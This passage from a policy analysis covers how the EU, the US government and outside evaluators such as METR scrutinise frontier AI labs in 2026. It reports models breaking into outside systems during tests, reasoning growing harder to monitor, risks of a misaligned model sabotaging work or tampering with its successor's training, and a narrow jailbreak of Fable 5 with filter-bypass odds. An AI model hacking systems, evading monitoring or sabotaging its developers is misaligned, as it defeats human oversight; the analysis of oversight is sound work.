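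Virkkunen described the questions to Euractiv in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked how labs prevent people, or an AI, from stealing a model, how much access they give to outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. More than 30 companies received questions about copyright. The safety questions went to a smaller group, and Virkkunen said some developers got no request because the Commission had already been in close contact with them. A company that ignores a request can expect a second one, and then a fine.

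These questions are mostly about what labs do, rather than whether their models are safe enough. Starting there makes sense because the Office can't judge a lab's evidence without knowing how the lab produced it.

The requests came a few weeks after labs disclosed that their models had broken into outside systems during tests. Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) reports that on September 11 a Commission spokesman told developers to "get their house in order" and mentioned the power to recall models. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that the AI Office had found OpenAI's and Anthropic's voluntary disclosures about the break-ins insufficient.

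Legal experts told Euronews that the AI Act may not cover these incidents. If their objection is that the models were still being tested, Article 55 addresses it, because it covers risks from a model's development as well as its sale and use. The code gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, and two days if the model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure.

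By late November, the Commission had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments and safeguards. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

The Commission is also clarifying the code's vaguer terms by publishing research. On October 28, it released *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a study of how to interpret the commitment on who in a company must manage systemic risk. The study analyses the commitment's wording, context and purpose, compares it with practice in other safety-critical industries, and offers companies a detailed checklist. The checklist isn't binding, but a company that ignores it may have to explain why its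 own arrangement is just as good, so the standard could become stricter without any change to the code's text.

### Whose definitions?

Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that the Office has little power over the definitions it enforces, because companies still largely decide what counts as safe, as a conclusive test, and as an adequate justification. She adds that companies can present these choices as technical when they are judgments about values. Wagner made much the same complaint about American agencies and toxic chemicals.

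One of her examples comes from OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra. When the model refused a dangerous task, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, assuming the model could have done the task. This cautious choice overstates the model's abilities rather than risk missing one. In another case, OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor, but released the model anyway and relied mainly on its good alignment. More testing couldn't settle whether that was acceptable, because the disagreement is about how much risk to take.

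The code's own wording supports part of this criticism. It defines "best practice" as whatever the developers of these models accept as best. The Ada Lovelace Institute observed that the third draft drew largely on what companies were already doing. The independent experts who wrote the code used many of the industry's concepts. The measurable capability levels, for instance, closely resemble the thresholds in the labs' own frameworks.

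The Office can check a company's claims for itself. Articles 91 to 93 of the Act allow it to demand documents, run its own evaluations and require corrections. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) explains the detailed rules for these evaluations, which came into force on August 10. The Office can ask for access through an API or, if necessary, to source code, and it can appoint independent experts to do the testing.

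This responds well to the worry that companies might misreport their results, but less well to Martino Lena's objection. An official can repeat a company's test and get the same score without learning whether the company's limit is too lax. To reject the limit, the Office would have to argue that the company's justification is inadequate, and the code gives no figure for acceptable risk to support that argument.

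However, the code often requires the "state of the art", which it defines as going beyond best practice. A determined regulator could use that phrase to hold every lab to the best method any of them has adopted, a standard much like the peer ceiling that Stelling and colleagues calculated, and then ask for more.

Martino Lena proposes that the Office publish a list of the points in a model's life cycle at which developers have to make value judgments, and that each company record what it chose and why. This wouldn't make any limit stricter, but officials could compare companies and ask the outliers to explain their choices.

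In an open letter that Uuk summarises, three research and advocacy groups urge the EU to build the capacity to verify what companies declare about themselves, including the results of safety tests, because the most demanding duties depend on those declarations. That work would require staff, and in July 2025 the chairs of the safety chapter advised the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people and to recruit as aggressively as the UK AI Security Institute, which pays technical experts far more than ordinary government salaries. The chairs had found the AI Office's staff exceptional but too few, and so busy with urgent deadlines that nobody had the job of following developments at the frontier.

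## What happened when the US government judged models by unpublished criteria?

The EU's code of practice is public, although the reports that companies file under it are private. In 2026, by contrast, the US government designed a review of frontier models in which the test, the pass mark and most of the procedure are secret. Before finishing the design, the government forced one company to take its best models offline and asked another to delay a release.

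### The order of June 2

Executive Order 14409 grew out of worries about hacking. In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find unknown flaws in software and write programs to exploit them. Through Project Glasswing, it gave the model to a small group of companies so that they could repair their own systems first. SiliconANGLE (2026), citing Politico, reports that an early draft of the order asked developers for access to such models up to 90 days before release. On June 2, President Trump signed a version that lowered the limit to 30 days.

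*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gives three departments 60 days to build a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities. They are the Treasury, the Department of War (acting through the National Security Agency, or NSA, which handles electronic intelligence) and Homeland Security (acting through its cybersecurity agency). They also set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". After consulting other officials, the director of the NSA decides whether a model qualifies.

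Developers can ask whether a model they are building is covered. If it is, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", and help officials choose those partners. The order sets no interval before a public release, though news reports often describe the period as 30 days before one. The order also says that nothing in this part authorises a mandatory licence.

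The benchmark measures what a model can do. A high score brings the model into the review, but the order doesn't specify what evidence would then show that the model is safe enough to release.

### Eighteen days of export controls

On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to Glasswing partners. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), testers including the US government and the UK AI Security Institute had spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable's safeguards. None had found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities.

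Researchers at Amazon then found a narrower one. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon told Anthropic. Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that on June 11 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on a call with White House officials about something else. At their suggestion, he repeated it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, adding that other labs' models worried him too. Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so it had little to gain from a false alarm.

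The next day, officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models. Shortly after 5 p.m., Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a letter requiring government approval before any foreign national could use either model. Export law can treat giving technology to a foreigner inside the US as an export, so the letter covered even Anthropic's foreign employees. The company couldn't check its users' nationality, and by 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everyone.

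Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the security concern and that it had received only verbal evidence. As Anthropic understood the jailbreak, a user essentially asked the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. It objected that if regulators recalled every model with a jailbreak this narrow, no lab could release anything.

Officials blamed Anthropic for the controls, telling Politico they were a last resort after hours of asking the company to cooperate, according to Fortune (2026). In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), administration officials complain that Anthropic had failed to "honor" the new executive order, while the company says the government had explicitly approved Fable's release. The order was a week old when Fable came out, and the departments had until August to set a threshold. Because the order was also voluntary, it is hard to see which requirement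 Anthropic could have broken.

The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the export limits. Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, reports that officials also suspected a China-linked group had used Mythos. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable's launch, after Anthropic had given more organisations access to Mythos. Better filters on Fable would not change who could use Mythos, so Anthropic needed to know which concerns it had to address.

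### How the models came back

Press accounts of the negotiations say that officials first insisted on safeguards nobody could bypass. Many AI security experts think no lab can currently build such safeguards. Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington, but by June 16 the talks had stalled. On June 26, the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 it lifted the controls on both models.

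Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes what had changed, which was a new filter that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time but also refuses more harmless coding requests. If a filter stops 99% of attempts independently, someone who tries 100 times still has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. The safeguard is therefore far from impossible to bypass, although Anthropic says that whatever gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker, and its monitoring might catch anyone so persistent.

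Anthropic says it also gave Amazon's task to eight other models, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, and all eight could produce the same exploit demonstration. If so, the jailbreak gave attackers nothing they couldn't get elsewhere. Anthropic ran this comparison itself, with a great deal of money at stake. But it adds that the Commerce Department's own testers, at CAISI, had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong", even though the department's secretary had found the safeguards inadequate.

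The government's first reaction was still defensible. Anthropic had said that a Mythos-class model was too dangerous for the public without strong safeguards, and officials had just learned of a gap in those safeguards. They couldn't tell from a few minor vulnerabilities how much more the same trick might unlock, so a short pause to find out was reasonable. Giving a company 90 minutes to respond to a concern without showing it the evidence is harder to defend.

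Lutnick's letter lifting the controls set terms for the future, which Sobhan (2026) lists in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, to cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. The department could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. All of these terms concern the company's conduct, and none is a test that the next model could pass or fail.

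Anthropic admitted that governments had "no agreed-upon standard for when to act" on a jailbreak, and began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It proposed scoring each jailbreak on four criteria: how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it enables, how little effort it needs, and how easily people can find it. On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's jailbreak would score low on the first two but might score high on the third, since it needed only a simple request. Anthropic didn't propose how to combine the four scores or what total should trigger a recall, the points on which it and the government had disagreed.

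OpenAI had a similar but less dramatic experience in late June, when it limited its new model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners and delayed the full public launch at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that this wasn't "quite the process that we think is optimal". Sobhan's report mentions no export controls in this case, and the government probably had little need for them two weeks after the Fable shutdown. Outsiders couldn't tell whether GPT-5.6 had failed a test or was waiting for one.

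### The secret framework

The order had also called for a voluntary framework to govern the reviews. On August 3, a White House official said the framework had been "complete by the deadline" (The Next Web) but wouldn't describe it. Staff briefed selected companies the next day. Piracy Monitor's *US framework finalized, for testing AI platforms' ability to run cyber attacks* names Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Meta among them, and Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) says Nvidia staff also took part.

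Some of the framework's contents leaked. According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either condition. During the 30-day review, the model must sit in a high-security environment, the developer must limit its own employees' access, and detailed logs must record who uses the model. Officials from several offices take part.

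The framework leaves out open models, which is a strange gap in a safety review. Anyone can download an open model, and nobody can recall it afterwards, whereas a company can switch off a closed model within hours, as Anthropic did.

On August 7, the non-profit Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act and asked which companies were taking part and what legal authority the government was relying on. It sued the offices involved on September 1. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) explains the group's argument that the executive branch was choosing which companies could release products, and who could use them, without oversight from Congress or the public. The White House science office soon released 132 pages. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that almost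 everything in them was redacted apart from the names of two officials.

That month, Protect Democracy narrowed its request, and the two sides reached an agreement. But on November 2, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the government had declined to produce the key documents. Its letter, dated October 30, came with an index of 30 records totalling 60 pages, all withheld in full. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes what the index lists:

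- the framework itself, seven pages long and dated July 31;
- a seven-page draft executive order from May, which the government identified as the record covering its legal authority;
- 28 messages to labs, 46 pages in all, naming the trusted partners cleared for early access to a covered model.

The earliest of the 28 messages dates from June 25, five weeks before the framework, so officials were already deciding who could use covered models while still writing the rules. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the refusal by November 6.

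### The parts of the standard

Set beside the six parts of an evidentiary standard, the order describes one procedure and the Fable 5 case followed another.

| Part | Executive Order 14409 | Fable 5 in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Claim** | Whether the model can hack well enough to count as "covered" | Whether the safeguards were good enough for the model to stay on sale |
| **Methods** | A classified benchmark | One report of a jailbreak, then tests of old and new safeguards |
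| **Who produces the evidence** | Government testers, with access from the developer | Amazon, then Anthropic and CAISI |
| **Threshold** | Classified | Never stated publicly |
| **Judge** | The director of the NSA | The commerce secretary |
| **If the evidence is inconclusive** | The order doesn't say | The model stays off the market until the government is satisfied |

Nobody disputed that the model behind Fable 5 was very good at hacking, so publishing the benchmark wouldn't have settled the argument. Anthropic lacked a rule about how strong safeguards must be and who decides. Its burden of proof also changed without warning. On June 9, it could sell the model based on its tests and, by its account, the government's approval. Three days later, it had to satisfy officials who hadn't told it what would be enough. In private talks, the requirement then apparently fell from perfect safeguards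 to a better filter and a set of promises. Jasanoff's account of negotiated standards fits this case well, except that the negotiators she studied had to defend the result in public.

Personal relations seem to have mattered too. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that, if Anthropic couldn't make its models impossible to jailbreak, an "attitude fix" might be enough. One anonymous remark doesn't prove that officials decided on that basis, but without published criteria they can't easily rule it out.

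### Reasons for secrecy

In its October letter, the government said disclosure "reasonably could be expected to cause grave damage to national security". It also said it had derived the names of trusted partners from confidential customer lists, which labs had submitted for national security purposes.

Some of the arguments for secrecy are persuasive. Hostile governments could use a list of partners to identify which companies to attack in order to reach the most dangerous models. A realistic hacking test may contain material that helps hackers, and a developer who knew the questions could train a model to score just below the threshold.

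These reasons apply much better to the benchmark and the partner list than to the framework. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) points out that the order classifies the benchmark and the threshold but not the framework. Officials have also been willing to go through the framework with a room full of company representatives. The government could keep the benchmark secret and still state what a developer has to show, who decides, how long they may take and what happens if they are unsure, just as an examiner can keep the questions secret and still publish the syllabus, the marking scheme and the appeals procedure.

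Critics object first that outsiders can't check the standard models must meet. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, wrote in July that nobody knew what had made the models too dangerous to release or what would make them safe enough (Londoño (2026), in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*). Officials could also tighten or loosen a secret standard from one model to the next without anyone outside noticing. When a lab rewrites its own safety framework, critics can at least compare the versions.

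Critics also object that the NSA helps to write the test and then applies it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that this leaves nobody with the relevant expertise to catch the NSA's errors. Combining the two jobs is normal. The FDA also writes guidance on evidence and judges drugs by it, but it publishes the guidance and often asks outside advisers to review the evidence. The NSA writes the test with two other departments, but all three belong to the same administration. If the reports are right that the NSA wanted export controls before Fable 5 came out, it was also hardly neutral.

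The federation proposes that research centres such as MITRE and MIT Lincoln Laboratory assess the standards. These centres already have secure facilities and take no money from AI developers, but they depend on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. They would be a good check on technical mistakes but a weaker one on political pressure. The federation also wants the government's standards institute to publish its criteria for trusted partners, which it could easily do without revealing any names.

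The last criticism is that the framework favors the companies that have already seen it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reviewed a draft and sent the White House joint comments, according to Politico reporting cited in Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026). They asked to keep running A/B tests (trials that compare two versions of a product) during development without government interference, and the White House agreed. Smaller developers, academics and the public had no chance to comment on that rule, though it may be sensible. Companies that know the rules can also prepare for a review months ahead, while a new competitor may learn them only when it is invited to take part.

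This advantage has limits. Many of the companies left out have models too weak for the framework to cover. Anthropic had worked with the government for weeks on the approach behind the executive order, but officials still forced its best models offline ten days after the president signed the order.

### Is this worse than licensing?

Londoño thinks a formal "FDA for AI" would be a bad idea, and that the White House has created something worse. He argues that a licensing agency must decide on technical grounds, publish its reasons, allow appeals and answer to Congress. In June, Anthropic had to negotiate privately to reverse a decision based on verbal evidence, and the public learned the details from the press. He calls the result a "licensing system in disguise".

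He is right about accountability. Even when the FDA approved aducanumab on grounds its advisers hadn't voted on, the public could read the advisers' vote and the statistician's objections, and see that the agency had changed its argument. The public has no such record for GPT-5.6. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, told Fortune that the export-control letter was on "very shaky legal ground", partly because it relied on powers never designed for AI systems that people use over the internet. But Anthropic complied and negotiated, and the government withdrew the controls without having to defend them in court.

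Londoño also writes that companies that don't submit to the voluntary tests will probably face retaliation. But in the Fable case, Anthropic had let the government test the model before launch, and that didn't protect it.

His comparison is weaker on delay. Fable 5 was unavailable for less than three weeks, and the order's review lasts at most 30 days and covers few models. The FDA's first deadlines gave it about a year to review an ordinary drug. If a licensing agency for AI were even half as slow, it would delay every covered model, including those nobody had reason to suspect, for far longer than the government delayed Fable. A company might reasonably prefer a small risk of arbitrary treatment to a guaranteed delay, though its customers and the public might not.

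A licensing law also wouldn't necessarily prevent a repeat of what happened in June. Lutnick used export-control powers that predated the order, and he could use them against a licensed model too, unless Congress limited them. Londoño wants Congress to do something like that, with a system confined to significant risks and checks on the regulators who run it. Anthropic asked for much the same on the night it switched off its models, saying the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

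## Do outside evaluators change what labs have to show?

Outside evaluators have persuaded some labs to disclose more evidence, and occasionally to correct it. They cannot stop a model's release, and usually can't make a lab reply. Labs mostly grant access through private contracts. Brundage and colleagues point out that the public rarely sees the terms, and that developers can strongly influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and what the evaluators publish.

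### What evaluators get to see

Until recently, outsiders often tested only the finished model, shortly before release. Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, thinks this is too late. Its paper *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that a misaligned model could do damage inside the company long before release, for example by tampering with the training of its successor. Much of the risk also depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, which nobody can assess by testing the model alone. Apollo wants evaluators to work inside labs with the same access as employees. It has been preparing to do this work itself, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but its point about timing holds whoever does the testing.

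METR has come closest to this kind of access. In its pilot with four labs, from mid-February to mid-March 2026, it tested internal models and could read their raw reasoning. It then wrote a private report for each company and could disclose only the non-public evidence that the companies approved, according to backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. METR's *Updates* also lists two exercises, one at Anthropic and one at OpenAI, in which outsiders spent three weeks attacking the lab's internal monitoring and found new vulnerabilities.

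Anthropic went further on October 15, when its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team, which would publish its risk assessments. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions. Anthropic can still require them to redact some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

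METR's terms have varied a good deal within a single year:

| | What METR saw | What the lab could do to the text |
|---|---|---|
| **Pilot with four labs, February–March** | Internal models with their raw reasoning, and non-public evidence | Decide which non-public evidence METR could disclose |
| **Review of Anthropic's misalignment case, October** | Anthropic's internal risk report | Veto the review or redact any part of it |
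| **Assessment of research speed at Anthropic, November** | A private risk report and extensive internal data | Redact non-public information, but not conceal that it had done so |

Government institutes also mostly depend on the labs' consent. The American institute that later became CAISI signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 for access to new models before and after release. The UK AI Security Institute also tests models by arrangement with the labs, sometimes before release and with the safeguards off, and publishes many of its findings. Taxpayers fund both institutes, so they rely on the labs for access but not for money. The EU AI Office, by contrast, can demand access by law.

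### Who pays, and who knows whom

METR gets most of its money from donations. It says it has never accepted funding from AI companies and can't take donations from employees of frontier labs, though it uses large amounts of free model access from the companies. Some of its money comes from the UK AI Security Institute and a small contract with the EU AI Office. In the six months to August 2026, it raised about $71 million in commitments, so it could probably keep operating if it lost a lab's goodwill, but it would find it harder to do its work without the lab's data.

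Anthropic says its evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company or depend on it financially. One evaluator it has chosen, Accenture, is a consulting firm that announced a commercial partnership with Anthropic in December 2025. Accenture is large enough not to depend on one partner, but few people would call it disinterested.

Evaluators can have social as well as financial ties to labs. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some lab staff. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would probably require METR to withdraw from auditing Anthropic. Gyges also thinks that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it grants METR. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the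 supervisors whom governments place inside banks, but a bank can't remove its supervisors.

Gyges wrote in September, before METR published its most critical reviews of Anthropic. Those reviews are some evidence that social ties haven't stopped METR from criticizing the company, although nobody knows what a team without those ties would have written. The reviews don't answer the objection about authority.

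Access also creates risks for the lab, because every outsider who sees an unreleased model could leak it. METR (2026) sorts its information into six levels of confidentiality, and at the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know which developer they are working with. This protects the lab but prevents most of METR's own staff from checking the work. Outside testing can also cause harm directly. Anthropic reports that all four break-ins to real systems by its models happened in tests built by the same outside partner, after a misconfiguration connected the models to the internet.

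### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic began this series of reviews in 2025 with a report on whether its models might sabotage the company's work. Anthropic argued that the risk was "very low but not negligible" and gave METR both redacted and unredacted drafts, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR could therefore see what was withheld from the public, but it conceded that its methods wouldn't have withstood a developer trying to game the review.

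In its May 2026 review of the February risk report, METR disputed Anthropic's reasoning as well as its survey. It objected that AI might greatly speed up AI research before being able to automate all of it, and that this speedup could also be dangerous. It recommended larger surveys with more finely graded answers, and other measurements that would give earlier warning.

METR expected Anthropic to correct the public report, so it published two reviews, one of the original and one that anticipated the corrections. It advised readers to use the first review. This was a good decision because a reviewer who discusses only the corrected version hides how weak the lab's evidence was when the lab first relied on it.

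The October review examined Anthropic's claim that catastrophic harm from misaligned models was unlikely. Jurkovic and colleagues agreed, as a best guess, that the risk from the July models was low, but they based this mainly on the models' limited abilities rather than on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

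When a reviewer accepts a lab's safety claim mostly because the models aren't capable enough, the endorsement is much weaker than it sounds. It holds only until somebody trains a more capable model, which at the current pace could happen within months.

The confidential material also included examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version of its report. These led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had good security reasons for withholding the examples, but readers of the public report would have had too favourable a view of the monitoring, and could not have known this until METR published its review.

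In November, METR used its greater access to estimate how fast Anthropic's models were improving. It found that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and thought that most of the increase probably came from AI helping with the research. On the same day, METR published its review of the August risk report's section on automated research and said the section had understated the acceleration.

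METR printed a table of the important items it could and couldn't discuss in place of the evidence Anthropic had redacted. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the redacted information. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it.

The ambiguity of the hidden evidence matters more than the amount removed. Because experts could reasonably read it in different ways, readers have to trust METR's judgment as well as its honesty. If the evidence had been a single clear measurement, they would only have had to trust METR to report it honestly.

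### Did the reviews change anything?

Five days after METR's November reports, Anthropic said in its prospectus that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research. Anthropic had been given the chance to redact METR's conclusions, so it probably knew them by then, and they may have influenced the statement. But the reason Anthropic gave was its own expectations about future models, and it had begun strengthening the prospectus's warnings about acceleration before METR published.

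The fourth break-in is clearer evidence of METR's influence. Anthropic missed the transcripts in its first search and noticed them only in August, while it was assembling material to share with METR. METR hadn't discovered anything at that point, but having to put the records in order for an outsider led Anthropic to find its own mistake.

METR's arrangement with Anthropic has also become less restrictive. Anthropic had a veto over the October review and now has a right of redaction, which METR can disclose. Jurkovic and colleagues had agreed to their terms before Anthropic announced the new ones, and they expected different terms in future. But Anthropic made these changes voluntarily, so another lab could refuse them, and Anthropic could presumably withdraw them.

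### How often companies respond in public

Anthropic invites more scrutiny than most companies do, so its reviews are a poor guide to the whole industry. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center on November 18, 2026, covers the industry more broadly. Stephen Casper and three colleagues at the centre collected 449 reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations. The reports date from March 2023 to August 2026 and contain 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models.

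| | Number of findings |
|---|---|
| All findings in the 449 reports | 1,120 |
| Adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that may describe a credible hazard | 211 |
| Findings that met the criteria for significant risk | 179 |
| Significant findings without a specific and proportionate public response from the company | 154 (86%) |

Casper and colleagues used the labs' own safety frameworks to decide what counted as a credible hazard. A company therefore can't easily complain that they counted trivial flaws, but they would probably have left out a harm that no lab's framework covers. They set the criteria for significant risk in advance, which limits the temptation to choose criteria that give a striking result.

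A response counted only if the lab publicly documented a specific measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and explicitly linked it to the finding. For example, if an evaluator published a jailbreak and the lab blocked it a month later but reported only "improved safeguards" in its next system card, the finding would still count as having no response.

So the 86% isn't the share of findings that companies ignored. A company may fix a flaw quietly because an announcement would help attackers target people still using older software, or because its lawyers don't want it to admit the flaw. It may also have already known about the flaw and see no reason to credit anyone. Some of the most effective evaluations may be missing from the count because the evaluator reported the problem privately and the lab fixed it before release.

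The true share of findings with no response, public or private, could therefore be well below 86%, but it would have to be very far below to be reassuring. If companies had silently fixed half of the 154, 77 significant findings, or 43% of the total, would still have no fix. Casper and colleagues conclude only that there is limited public evidence that developers consistently respond in ways outsiders can attribute and verify. That would be true even if every lab were fixing its models privately.

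Governments did little more. Casper and colleagues documented some uptake in policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings (19%), and only one of those cases involved binding action. This is partly because the European Commission couldn't enforce the AI Act's rules on these models until August 2026, the month the study ends. It will be more worrying if the number of binding actions is still close to zero after a few years of enforcement.

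### Access is not evidence

An evaluator can work inside a lab with an employee's login and still learn nothing that changes anyone's mind. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to ensure that access produces useful results. Good laboratory practice had a similar weakness, since an inspector could examine every record of a test that was unable to detect the harm. Irene Solaiman, policy chief of the AI platform Hugging Face, said of Anthropic's arrangement with METR that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes.

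Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, wants evaluators to publish as much as possible of the evidence behind their conclusions. She accepts that outside scientists will have to trust evaluators not to lie, but thinks they shouldn't have to trust the evaluators' judgment on hard scientific questions. Published evidence would let competing labs copy one another's safety methods. It would also bring in scientists who don't profit from faster development, and it would expose evaluators who are incompetent or too friendly to labs. Cotra says METR's August investigation of an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face comes close to what she wants. METR described its methods in an appendix but didn't publish its prompts or code.

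The November assessment fell well short of this ideal, although METR still held it. Cotra wants labs to learn from one another's evidence, which Anthropic said it was trying to prevent. Cotra has the stronger case when the evidence concerns a better way to monitor models, but publishing how a lab doubled its pace of research could speed up the progress that worries the evaluators. No transparency rule will suit both kinds of evidence, but METR's table of withheld items at least shows readers where the gaps are.

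Brundage and colleagues suggest handling secrets differently, with auditors publishing a summary or redacted report and giving the full version to the company's board and, in some cases, to a regulator. Under this arrangement, somebody other than Anthropic and METR could have judged whether the hidden evidence in the November assessment supported its conclusions.

### Levels of assurance

Two reports may both be called "independent" even if one team read a document and the other spent months inside the company. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit deserves.

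| Level | What the auditors do | Recommended use |
|---|---|---|
| **AAL-1** | Match the best current practice, relying heavily on what the company tells them | Starting point for all frontier AI |
| **AAL-2** | See more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and assess risks across the company | Near-term goal for the leading developers |
| **AAL-3** | Take still less for granted about the company's systems and processes | None yet, because it isn't feasible |
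| **AAL-4** | Rule out significant deception by the company | None yet, because it isn't feasible |

METR's October review of Anthropic, which relied on a document the company had written, looks closer to AAL-1. METR's November work came closer to AAL-2 on one question, the speed of research. Neither could have ruled out that Anthropic was deceiving METR, though this isn't an accusation. An AAL rating makes that limitation clearer than the word "independent" does.

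The proposal would also require auditors to disclose their financial ties, and staff to wait for a period before moving between a lab and an auditor. Standard contracts would stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. Auditors would choose their own measures rather than only confirming the company's, and the company could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. Brundage and colleagues also want a body that audits the auditors and can revoke their accreditation. They model it on the board that Congress created in 2002 to oversee company auditors, after Arthur Andersen had approved Enron's misleading accounts while earning large fees from Enron.

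Several people who work for METR, Apollo and other evaluation organisations helped write the paper, and those organisations could expect more work if labs adopted its rules. The rules would also restrict those organisations, which makes the proposal more credible. A larger problem is that labs can ignore the proposal, as they can the best-practice document that the international network of government AI institutes issued in July 2026. Shared guidance can make evaluations easier to compare, but it doesn't entitle an evaluator to access to a model.

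### What inspectors can do in other industries

The Belfer Center study compares AI evaluators with the bodies that oversee food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. It concludes that companies would respond more consistently if AI had similar formal mechanisms for access, response, repair, verification and follow-up. American examples show how much these bodies differ from METR, and from one another:

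| | Why the company lets them in | What happens after a bad finding |
|---|---|---|
| **METR at Anthropic** | Anthropic agreed to it | METR can publish its conclusions, and Anthropic decides what to do |
| **Auditor of a listed company** | The law requires an audit, though the company chooses and pays the auditor | The auditor can refuse to approve the accounts |
| **FDA inspector at a drug factory** | The law gives inspectors a right of entry | The FDA expects a written reply within 15 business days, and can go to court |
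| **Resident inspector at a nuclear plant** | The plant's licence depends on it | The regulator can order the plant to shut down |
| **National Transportation Safety Board** | The law lets it investigate accidents | The board can only recommend changes, but the transport secretary must reply in writing within 90 days |

A listed company chooses and pays its own financial auditor, but it is required to have one, whereas Anthropic can currently do without an outside evaluator. An auditor that can't get the records it needs can decline to give an opinion, which creates a serious problem for the company with its investors. If an AI evaluator withdraws, the only consequence for the lab may be a shorter system card.

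The transport board resembles METR more closely, since it investigates and publishes but can't ground an aircraft. Its advantage is that the government department, rather than the airlines, must reply by a deadline. A similar duty on AI labs would have made them say publicly whether they had fixed each of the 154 problems in the Belfer study, or why they hadn't, though it wouldn't have forced them to fix any. Casper and colleagues then wouldn't have had to guess what the labs' silence meant.

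## Who should have to prove what before a model is released?

Legislators can assign the burden of proof for AI safety in three main ways. They can let labs release a model unless the government shows it is harmful. They can let labs release a model but require them to disclose their evidence about its risks. Or they can forbid a release until the lab has shown the model is safe enough. The choice matters most when the evidence is inconclusive, as it often is for frontier models.

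An imaginary lab wants to know whether its new model helps novices with a laboratory task resembling one step in making a biological weapon. It gives 20 volunteers the model and the internet, and another 20 the internet alone. Nine people in the first group succeed (45%), compared with five in the second (25%). With so few volunteers, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −9 to +49 percentage points, so the model may not help at all or may nearly triple a novice's chance of success.

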